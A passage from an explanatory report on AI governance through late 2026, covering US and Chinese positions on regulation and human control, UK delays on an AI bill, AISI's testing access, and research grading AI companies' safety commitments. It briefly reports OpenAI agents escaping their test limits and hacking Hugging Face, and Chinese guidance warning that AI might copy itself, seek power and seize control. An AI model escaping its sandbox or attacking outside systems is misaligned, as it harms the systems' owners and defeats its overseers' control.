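News organisations disagree about what he said next. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), based on White House press pool reports, has the same words. But Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

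Two of these three outlets report that Trump said "robust", which would mean he was rejecting strong rules of any kind, including American ones. That is hard to reconcile with his tolerance for guardrails. "Globalist" fits his record better, because it would mean he was rejecting international rules, as his officials had done in New Delhi in February. The practical difference may be small, since in every version he also opposed "anything to control and stifle" the technology.

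His position changed less over the autumn than the words "hoax" and "guardrails" suggest, since someone can dismiss the risk of human extinction and still want protection against hackers. In November he conceded more openly that AI has dangers, but he still would not accept rules that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

### Which American texts had legal effect?

| Text | Legal effect |
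|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Bound federal agencies and led to reporting duties for developers; ended on 20 January 2025 |
| Executive Orders 14148 and 14179, January 2025 | Revoked the 2023 order and made agencies review what they had done under it |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | None of its own; depends on later orders and agency decisions |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Binds agencies; developers take part voluntarily |
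| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Binds national security agencies, and affects companies through their government contracts |
| "Hoax" remark, September 2026 | None |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Coordinates federal work; the announcement placed no duties on companies |
| Remarks on guardrails and regulation, November 2026 | None |

Speeches can still affect policy, because officials and members of Congress use them to judge what the president will accept. But IANS noted that the Shenzhen remarks, as the press pool reported them, did not identify any new executive action, bill or rule to withdraw.

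The administration is willing to impose binding rules when the danger is that China will take the lead. Days before the speech, the Commerce Department issued a rule on advanced chips that would impose licensing requirements involving data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. According to Business Standard, the rule is meant to restrict China and other adversaries from accessing computing power outside their borders.

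### What Chinese official texts say about control

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In the official English text, China calls on developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and to make it easier to explain and predict. It also calls for cooperation against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. The initiative does not describe how people might lose control. Much of it concerns fairness between countries, including every country's right to develop AI. It also opposes "technological monopolies" and unilateral measures that disrupt supply chains, plainly objecting to American controls on chips without naming the United States.

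On 9 September 2024, a Chinese standards committee known as TC260 turned the initiative into more technical guidance. The committee warned that AI might in future acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to "seize control from humans". The quotation is from the committee's own English version, reproduced in *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (SESEC, 2024) by a European project that follows Chinese standards.

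TC260's warning is more explicit than DSIT's paper of February 2024. But TC260 listed it among ethical risks, near discrimination and disruption of the social order, and said little about when the danger might arise. The general approach in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* is to match each type of risk with technical and managerial measures, and to combine government oversight with industry self-regulation and public scrutiny.

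The committee gave the subject more weight in Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, which includes preventing loss of control among its governing principles. The new version shows growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It also covers AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI's effects on jobs, according to Longterm Wiki. The framework includes specific technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life, as described in SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

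Neither version is binding. Sheehan and Singer treat the second version as evidence of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand the risks, which may differ from the leadership's view. But China's internet regulator helped develop that version, along with companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, so it is probably closer to official policy than the UK's 2023 discussion paper. It may also influence later standards and rules.

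The word "controllable" is common in Chinese policy, but its meaning depends on the context. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* translates the aim of Framework 2.0 as a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable AI development ecosystem". "Controllable" can mean that people can supervise a system, that the state can police what it produces, or that China does not depend on foreign suppliers. Sheehan and Singer note that the Communist Party's focus on information content is as strong as ever. TC260's warning about AI seizing control is clearly about the system's own behaviour, but a general call for controllable AI may not be.

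### Xi's statements in 2026

At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that their two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts his request for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi made the same appeal in Shenzhen on 19 November and asked both countries to address security risks from AI.

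Xi talked mostly about growth to the wider APEC audience. He called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth", urged governments to encourage AI in industry, and offered $20 million for APEC cooperation. Xi and Trump both want rapid adoption, but Xi presents human control as a shared duty of the two leading powers, while Trump mostly presents regulation as a threat to American progress.

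Xi's appeals may not reveal much about Chinese policy, because a country facing American export controls gains from appearing responsible and from being treated as an equal in talks. China also published Framework 2.0 in both Chinese and English, so foreign governments were part of the intended audience. But diplomacy does not easily explain the detailed guidance for developers, most of which would be useless as propaganda. China's technical advisers are probably sincere in their concern about loss of control, but it is less clear how much Xi would give up to reduce the risk.

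### Have the two leaders agreed on anything?

CBS News reported in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. Such a channel could help if, for example, one country detected a dangerous incident that might spread to the other's networks, but it would not oblige either country to restrain its own developers.

A claim from November is more doubtful. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but did not specify any. It also reported that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into its definition.

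Other coverage that day gives a different impression. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) focuses on how far apart the leaders were. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), describes an agreement to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", which is much broader than AI. Until either government publishes guardrails, it is safer to assume only that the leaders agreed to keep talking.

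### South Korea, India and Japan

When South Korea's science ministry opened the country's AI safety institute in November 2024, it said the institute would respond to dangers from the technical limits of AI, human misuse and loss of control over AI. The institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, described it as a partner for Korean companies, not a regulator, and said it would help them compete abroad by removing risks that held them back. In this view, safety work supports the country's ambition to become a leading AI power.

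The AI Governance Guidelines that India's technology ministry published in November 2025 also list loss of control among the risks of AI, along with malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency and threats to national security. The ministry nevertheless concluded that India did not need a separate AI law, given its current assessment of the risks. One of the guidelines' principles, "Innovation over Restraint", is that India should put responsible innovation ahead of caution, other things being equal. The main reason is that the ministry expects AI to help India develop by widening access to services and raising living standards.

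Japan's government was more worried about being left behind. The Cabinet Office said the country needed its 2025 law promoting AI because Japan lagged in developing and using the technology and many of its people were anxious about it. The dangers named in the law are familiar forms of misuse and carelessness, such as crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. The government wants Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. It sees reducing risk and catching up as parts of the same policy because it thinks wider use depends on public trust.

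### Why the governments reach different conclusions

| Government | Does it name loss of control? | What it puts first |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | Yes, in a definition that triggered reporting | Managing risks in order to gain the benefits |
| United States, since 2025 | Requires control over its own military and intelligence systems, but says little about the wider risk | Staying ahead, followed by cyber and weapons threats |
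| China | Yes, in technical guidance and in Xi's appeals | Development and security together |
| South Korea | Yes, alongside misuse and technical limits | Competitive companies, with safety as a help |
| India | Yes, in a list of risks | Innovation and development |
| Japan | Not in its main explanation for the 2025 law | Catching up |

A government can evidently name loss of control as a risk without committing itself to much. India names it but sees no need for a new law, and South Korea gave the problem to an institute that does not regulate. Biden's order was the only text in the table that required companies to report evidence bearing on the risk to the government, and it lasted less than 15 months.

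Most of the disagreement is about what a country would lose by regulating AI alone. The Trump administration argues that rules slow American companies while Chinese ones catch up, and that a less scrupulous power would then have the best technology. This argument is strong when the risk is misuse by a rival state, because a lead in AI helps with defence, but much weaker when the risk is loss of control, because there is no advantage in being first to build a system that nobody can control.

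Trump's condition for guardrails is that they must not leave the United States far behind China. Rules that bound both countries equally would meet it most easily. Xi has asked for cooperation on safety, though he has not publicly offered limits that outsiders could verify. But the Trump administration rejects international regulation, which would include such an agreement. That leaves domestic rules too light to slow American companies, or informal arrangements with China such as the safety channel.

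## What has the UK done about its 2024 promises?

The UK government kept many of the smaller promises that DSIT made in February 2024, such as guidance for employers and published plans from regulators. It has not introduced a law on frontier AI, although Labour promised one before winning the election that July. Ministers now describe the dangers much more strongly than they did in 2024, but they have become vaguer about legislating.

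### Which promises did the government keep?

DSIT met most of its spring 2024 deadlines for practical work. The record is poorer on the promises about risk across the whole economy and about the developers of the most advanced models.

| Promise | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction to AI assurance | Spring 2024 | Kept, February 2024 |
| Guidance on AI in recruitment | Spring 2024 | Kept, March 2024 |
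| Pilot advice service for innovators | Spring 2024 | Kept, April 2024 |
| Plans from regulators | 30 April 2024 | Kept, around the deadline |
| Steering committee of government and regulators | Spring 2024 | Kept, by May 2024 |
| Call for views on securing AI models | Spring 2024 | Kept, May 2024; a voluntary code of practice followed in January 2025 |
| First international scientific report | Spring 2024 | Kept, May 2024, as an interim edition |
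| Minimum standard for companies selling AI | End of 2024 | Late; only a draft for consultation by the deadline |
| Consultation on a register of AI risks | From spring 2024 | Unclear |
| Discussion papers on regulating highly capable AI | "Over the coming months" | Unclear |
| Update on new responsibilities for frontier developers | End of 2024 | Changed; a new government promised a consultation on a law instead |

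The government kept its promise to set up a steering committee, which DSIT wanted to coordinate the regulators, but MPs on the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found it too weak. Their May 2024 report, *Governance of AI*, noted that the government still intended to rely on its five principles. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, the MPs expected general-purpose AI to cause overlaps between regulators and confusion about who was responsible. They thought the government should develop the coordinating role much further and give it more power.

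There is no clear public record of what happened to the risk register or the discussion papers, though this does not prove that officials dropped the work. DSIT had planned only "targeted engagement" on the register, which could have taken place in private, and officials may have used what experts told them when they worked on Labour's bill. The papers matter more than the register because DSIT had promised to publish them and they would have addressed questions ministers had to answer before drafting a law.

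Most of the promises DSIT kept did not require it to decide how far to regulate. The update on frontier developers, however, would have required ministers to say which duties they favoured. The election came before the update, and the decision passed to Labour.

### What happened to the AI bill?

Labour's first King's Speech, in July 2024, committed ministers only to "seek to establish" suitable legislation. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, was more definite that November, when he told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within the next year. He wanted to turn the companies' voluntary agreements on testing into legal duties and to make AISI independent of ministers.

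In January 2025 the government replied to the science committee's report. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) reports that the government agreed AI-specific legislation was required and said it would "shortly" publish a consultation on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. This was a much firmer position than in 2024, when DSIT would only consider a law if five conditions were met.

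Ministers began postponing the bill within weeks. In February 2025 The Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that they had delayed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and because they feared making the UK less attractive to AI companies. The government said it still intended to legislate. In June the newspaper reported that Kyle now planned a more comprehensive bill, covering safety and copyright, for the next session of Parliament.

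Combining AI regulation with copyright made some sense, because many members of Parliament cared strongly about copyright and would probably have tried to add it to any AI bill. But it also tied a narrow measure on a few developers to a dispute that DSIT's working group of AI companies and copyright holders had already failed to resolve.

By January 2026, peers from several parties were asking where the bill was. In a House of Lords debate on 8 January, the Conservative Lord Colgrain said the government had "stalled" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He argued that the delay also hurt business, because companies had to prepare for potentially heavy rules that might never come. Baroness Cass, an independent, said that despite Labour's manifesto the country still had no legislative framework, which put it at significant risk.

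The session ended without a bill. On 4 June 2026, in another Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer said that ministers were legislating on cybersecurity but "have hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety". The peer attributed this to a fear of impeding growth, and pointed to Europe as a place where regulation had damaged innovation.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave a different reason on 8 July, in oral evidence for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He said the UK was the only country outside the United States that could test closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He argued that the UK had won this access "as a result of capability, not statute", so anyone proposing a law had to show it would work better. He did not rule out putting the arrangement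 into law at some point.

Narayan's argument about access is reasonable. The companies train their models abroad, and a clumsy law might make them less willing to share those models with British officials. But the promised bill was about binding requirements on developers, and access to a model gives the government no say over what a developer does with it. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, raised this with Narayan, who accepted that "We cannot stop those models". Narayan added that Britain could not stop highly capable Chinese models either, many of which anyone can download, so the country had to make itself more resilient.

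The latest reason for the delay came on 30 November 2026, when MPs asked Andy Burnham, who had become Prime Minister that summer, whether he would introduce an AI bill. He indicated that countries should agree on common principles before the UK legislated further, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government still had no timetable for a bill. Ten days earlier, it had replied to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had called in September for comprehensive AI legislation. In that reply, the government emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators, much as the Conservatives had in their 2023 white paper.

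Ministers once said that a law was required and now say that other countries should agree on principles first. Each reason for waiting may have been sincere, but the reasons have little in common, and none came with a new date that the government kept.

### What changed at AISI?

At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to help develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI.

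Kyle said the institute's work would not change. This was only partly true, because the remit DSIT gave the institute in 2024 was broader and included AI's effects on society. But loss of control stayed in the remit, and Narayan told MPs in July 2026 that the institute was examining it alongside cyber and weapons risks. The new name probably affected the government's presentation of AI safety more than the tests.

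AISI did not gain the independence that Kyle had proposed. It remained part of DSIT until July 2026 and then moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the government.

The institute's current budget is hard to establish. It started with £100 million. In November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that the latest Budget had provided another £500 million, on top of £200 million from the previous Spending Review. The £500 million also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, and the office did not say how much would go to testing frontier models. Narayan said in October that AISI had "over a hundred exceptional technical experts".

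AISI's access to models has improved since 2024 but still depends on developers' goodwill. In May 2024 the science committee reported that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. Rowe notes in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to identify any developers that had refused, since refusing would have broken the agreement they made at Bletchley.

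Two years later Narayan told MPs that AISI had evaluated all the core frontier models recently released by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. But Maynard pointed out that AISI had been unable to verify how well the safeguards worked in the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that its results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were interim and came from a shortened testing period. Narayan disputed the suggestion that AISI could not evaluate the models properly, and offered to send the committee more detail.

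The two were arguing about different things. AISI may well have tested every important model, as Narayan said, and still not had the time or the final version it needed to reach a firm conclusion. A law could require companies to provide both, which AISI currently has to negotiate for.

The US government can also affect the UK's access to models. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, said at the July hearing that the United States had recently delayed UK access to particular advanced models. In October, the UK government said that AISI was testing the latest generation, and that this followed work with the developers and the US government. Ministers who attribute access to British expertise omit the US role.

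### A new Prime Minister and the end of DSIT

Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as Prime Minister on 20 July 2026. Jones (2026) reported the same day, in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*, that Burnham was abolishing DSIT and adding science to business secretary Jonathan Reynolds's job. Johnstone (2026) reported, in *New UK prime minister unveils plan to 'rewire government'*, that Burnham made further changes on his first full day in office.

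The department that had made the 2024 promises was only three years old. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, explains where its main responsibilities went:

- The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, AISI and the use of AI in the public sector.
- A new AI Taskforce joined the office that serves the Prime Minister and Cabinet, with an adviser on AI to support it.
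- The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took on science and emerging industries.
- The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport took on online safety and the Government Digital Service.

Narayan kept the AI job and gained the right to attend Cabinet, though not as a full member. He works across the Cabinet Office and the business department.

Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, warned that Burnham might have divided responsibility for AI policy so widely that nobody could manage it effectively. It was unclear how much AI policy Narayan would oversee from day to day. A consultant who works with the government told Ball that he did not expect to get anything done before September or October, while officials changed departments. But Ball also quoted critics of DSIT, including Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at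 the Institute for Government, who said its problems included low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress on important policies.

For frontier AI, the change has the advantage that AISI and the people responsible for AI strategy now work close to the Prime Minister. Burnham's decision in November to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI also partly answers Ball's criticism. But no single department took over all of DSIT's promises, which makes it harder for Parliament to question anyone about the unfinished ones.

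### How the official warnings became stronger

MI5's head, Sir Ken McCallum, warned of loss of control in October 2025 more directly than ministers did that December, and members of Parliament pressed the government to do more. In a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025, recorded by Westminster Brief, a speaker who had worked for Ofcom, the communications regulator, compared AI with the internet. The speaker said that governments had held back from regulating the internet to support innovation, and a few large companies had come to dominate it. The speaker wanted the rules to cover more and to be enforced in new ways, because officials can audit a service provided by people more easily than one provided by AI.

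Lord Fairfax of Cameron, who opened the Lords debate in January, used McCallum's warning in his question to the government. He had help with his speech from ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. He asked ministers to:

1. recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction
2. prevent anyone from developing it in the UK
3. champion an international agreement to prohibit it

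Several peers shared his alarm, but not all. Baroness Bennett, of the Green Party, pointed to growing doubts among experts that language models would ever lead to human-level intelligence. She worried more that the country would come to depend on AI systems that stop working when the power or data supply fails. Baroness Kidron argued that AI would escape control because people had built systems in which "no one is responsible", and supported more autonomy and power for AISI.

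Narayan went further in his July evidence than he had in writing. Maynard quoted *AI Scenarios 2030*, a government report, on the possibility of "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". (This may be the full report on AI scenarios for 2030 that DSIT had promised.) Narayan replied that the existential scenario was one of several and was fairly unlikely, but that he took it very seriously because its impact would be so great. He called the risks from these models "the single most important set of risks for our country".

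Incidents that summer increased the pressure. In July, several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. On 4 September, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough and what the companies had to report after such an incident (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026).

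Narayan (2026) told Byrne in a letter on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He denied having sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the week before. Two weeks later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

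In his speech of 12 October, Narayan said the country was about to "cross the threshold into the age of super intelligence". A year earlier, Baroness Lloyd had treated superintelligent systems only as a possibility. Narayan also told companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but no British authority could enforce that instruction.

McCallum gave his next annual update the following day. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites it on hostile groups' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. These are forms of misuse, so by October 2026 MI5 had publicly raised the risks of both misuse and loss of control.

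Burnham completed the change on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of Commons committees question the Prime Minister. In writing, he described the world as "approaching a dangerous tipping point". In person he was blunter, saying "We're at the tipping point" (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*), though he was talking about AI causing significant harm in general.

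As evidence that the danger was already growing, Burnham also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November alone than in the previous six months combined (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Some of the rise in reports may come from organisations getting better at recognising AI in an attack. The figure is also evidence of misuse and only weak evidence about loss of control, for which Burnham relied on AISI's letter and on conversations with the companies, some of whose leaders had told the government that it needed to intervene.

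Burnham's statement included only part of what Lord Fairfax wanted. The Prime Minister sought an international agreement to keep AI under human control, but not to prohibit superintelligence, and he did not mention extinction.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government already had one relevant bill in Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025 to update 2018 rules on the networks and computer systems that essential services depend on. As introduced, the bill would require organisations to report a serious incident within 24 hours and submit a fuller report within 72 hours. Regulators could fine organisations up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for the worst breaches.

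On 12 October ministers proposed using the bill for AI as well. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the government would "explore strengthening" parts of the bill and the wider regime to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from emerging AI risks, including autonomous systems that evade human oversight. The government would also look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, in which something goes wrong without causing serious harm.

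Near misses are especially useful for studying loss of control because they can show how a disaster might begin before one happens. But the government had not decided who would report them or what would count as a near miss. It promised to work out these details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the organisations that would have to comply.

The bill is also designed around essential services, not AI developers. If an AI agent working for a water company caused a serious enough disruption by shutting down part of the company's network, the company would have to report it. The developer of the agent's underlying model would not have to report anything merely because it had built the model. If the same agent broke out of a developer's test environment and attacked a website that no essential service used, the bill as introduced would probably not require anyone to report it. The agents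 that attacked Hugging Face did something similar.

Ministers could change this because the bill lets them add requirements later, which could be faster than passing a separate AI law. But Burnham acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that it would assess the proposals against evidence from witnesses, including former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns.

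The November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions exposed another gap in the bill, whose new rules do not yet cover government services. In response, Burnham promised an amendment committing the government to review whether the rules should cover them. He also ordered an investigation into the attack and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences.

Some of the work described in the October announcement did not depend on the bill. Two pilots had used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems, and ministers decided to extend the programme. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were also planning how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

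### The four guardrails and the Manchester Compact

Burnham gave the Liaison Committee four principles, which his office calls guardrails:

1. **Control.** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. **Transparency.** Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. **Independent checks.** Outside experts can verify that developers are managing the risks, perhaps by working inside the companies.
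4. **Public benefit.** Developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

The third is the most specific, because an expert inside a company could see how the company uses a model before release, when much of the danger described in AISI's letter arises. The first describes the result everyone wants without explaining how to achieve it. None of the four limits what companies may build.

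Burnham wants the G20 to adopt these ideas in a Manchester Compact. AISI is to publish its proposed standards before the Miami meeting, where the UK takes over the group's presidency from the United States. Burnham hopes for agreement at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, a year after he warned of the tipping point. Business Quarter reports that he accepted governments might need to start introducing safeguards sooner.

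The G20 gives the UK an audience that includes the United States, China and India, none of which signed September's call for human control. But the G20 works by consensus, and President Trump opposes international rules that would restrain AI, so the compact will probably have to be voluntary or very general for the United States to accept it. Burnham seems aware of this. He described his principles to MPs as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", and said he was borrowing Trump's word.

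The plan also involves AI companies. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the weekend before his statement, and intended to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. He offered the companies AISI's help with independent evaluations, which they can decline.

### Who would have to obey?

| Measure | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|
| Four guardrails | Nobody |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody in law, unless countries make it a treaty |
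| AISI's proposed standards | Nobody, unless a law or contract adopts them |
| AI Cabinet committee | Ministers, who must support its decisions in public or resign |
| £500 million from the Budget | No company; it pays for testing and defence |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Data centres, managed IT providers and essential services, once the law is in force |
| Extra duties on AI incidents and near misses | Nobody yet; ministers have not decided what to add |
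| Amendment on government services | The government, which would have to hold a review but not act on it |

If Parliament passed the bill as ministers described it in November, a frontier developer still would not have to give AISI a model to test, and no authority could stop a release on safety grounds. A developer that also ran data centres in the UK would have to protect their buildings and networks and report serious attacks, but these duties would not cover how its models behave.

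The plans for December are mostly about defence. The government is due to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December to improve protection for businesses and the public. On 2 December, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case an attack disrupts their first.

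## Have AI companies kept the promises that governments asked of them?

Most leading AI companies have published the safety policies that governments asked for, but outsiders can check very little of the content of those policies. In Seoul in May 2024, companies made their hardest promise, that they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not contain. Most published policies leave that decision largely to the company, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause.

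Governments turned to promises partly because companies can sign a text within weeks, much faster than a legislature can pass a law. The Biden administration treated promises as a stopgap in 2023, and the companies said they would keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Paul Scharre, a director at the think tank CNAS, called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The promises stayed in place after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025).

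### Promises made in Washington and London

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- have their own staff and outsiders red-team their models
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
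- protect unreleased model weights
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- study risks to society, such as bias and threats to privacy
- build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges

The companies did not say how dangerous a model would have to be before they held it back. The first seven also limited their promises to models more powerful than any then available, so a company could avoid its promises by arguing that a new model was not powerful enough to be covered.

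That autumn, seven companies published the safety policies the UK had requested, which was easy because each company decided what its own policy would contain. Developers were slower to give AISI the early access they had agreed to at Bletchley. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that, in late April 2024, three of the four major developers involved had yet to provide it. When asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, DSIT said the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

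### The Seoul commitments

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists 16 original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The UK government's page for the commitments shows that 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia had also joined by 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, bringing the total to 20.

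Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how it would keep risks below them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

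This went much further than the White House commitments, but with two large qualifications. Companies would set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments only "as appropriate". They also reserved the right to change their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", if they explained the changes publicly. The promise not to deploy is in paragraph IV so, read literally, the text lets a company drop that promise as long as it publicly explains why.

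Twelve of the 20 companies published a framework. The eight that had not done so by November 2025 included all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists only six companies without one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two are probably IBM and Samsung, which signed but are not among these six or the twelve that published. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted twelve developers with a framework in September 2026, 19 months after the deadline. Mistral nevertheless signed the Paris Call that November.

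### How researchers have graded the companies

Wang and colleagues have checked the White House commitments most fully. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored every company, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year later than the first companies, did worst with 13%. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The body of the paper gives an average of 22.9%, but the company scores it describes work out at 17%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the American AI safety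 institute access to their models.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment, not that the company broke it. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. Some signatories also develop few models, so they have few weights to protect. The low scores are therefore clearer evidence of how little the public can verify than of misconduct.

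Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the twelve frameworks published after Seoul on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and no company scored above 34%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall does not depend on unsolved research problems.

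| Company | White House commitments, evidence to end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |
| G42 | Did not sign | 24% |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% |
| Magic | Did not sign | 11% |
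| Naver | Did not sign | 10% |

The two columns measure different things, so the lower numbers on the right do not mean that companies got worse. Wang's team gave a point for any adequate evidence of action. Stelling's team compared written policies with a deliberately ambitious standard, but did not check whether companies followed their policies or whether the policies would work. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

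Some of the detailed results relate directly to what the companies promised in Seoul. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. On loss of control, they typically described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply. Cohere excluded risks from autonomous AI, arguing that the studies behind them were not yet mature enough.

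### How the frameworks have changed

Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve framework revisions by seven companies. Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. If the 173 newly added commitments are included, slightly under half of all the changes were weakenings, so the frameworks are not simply shrinking.

Zhu also checked whether companies, when describing their own revisions, told readers what had changed and in which direction. They did not do so for 64% of changes, although they mentioned the general area in about half of these cases. Companies were more likely to leave out a weakening than a strengthening. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI that substantially accelerates research, "e.g. 2x" the 2020–2024 rate. It removed the number and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability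 levels.

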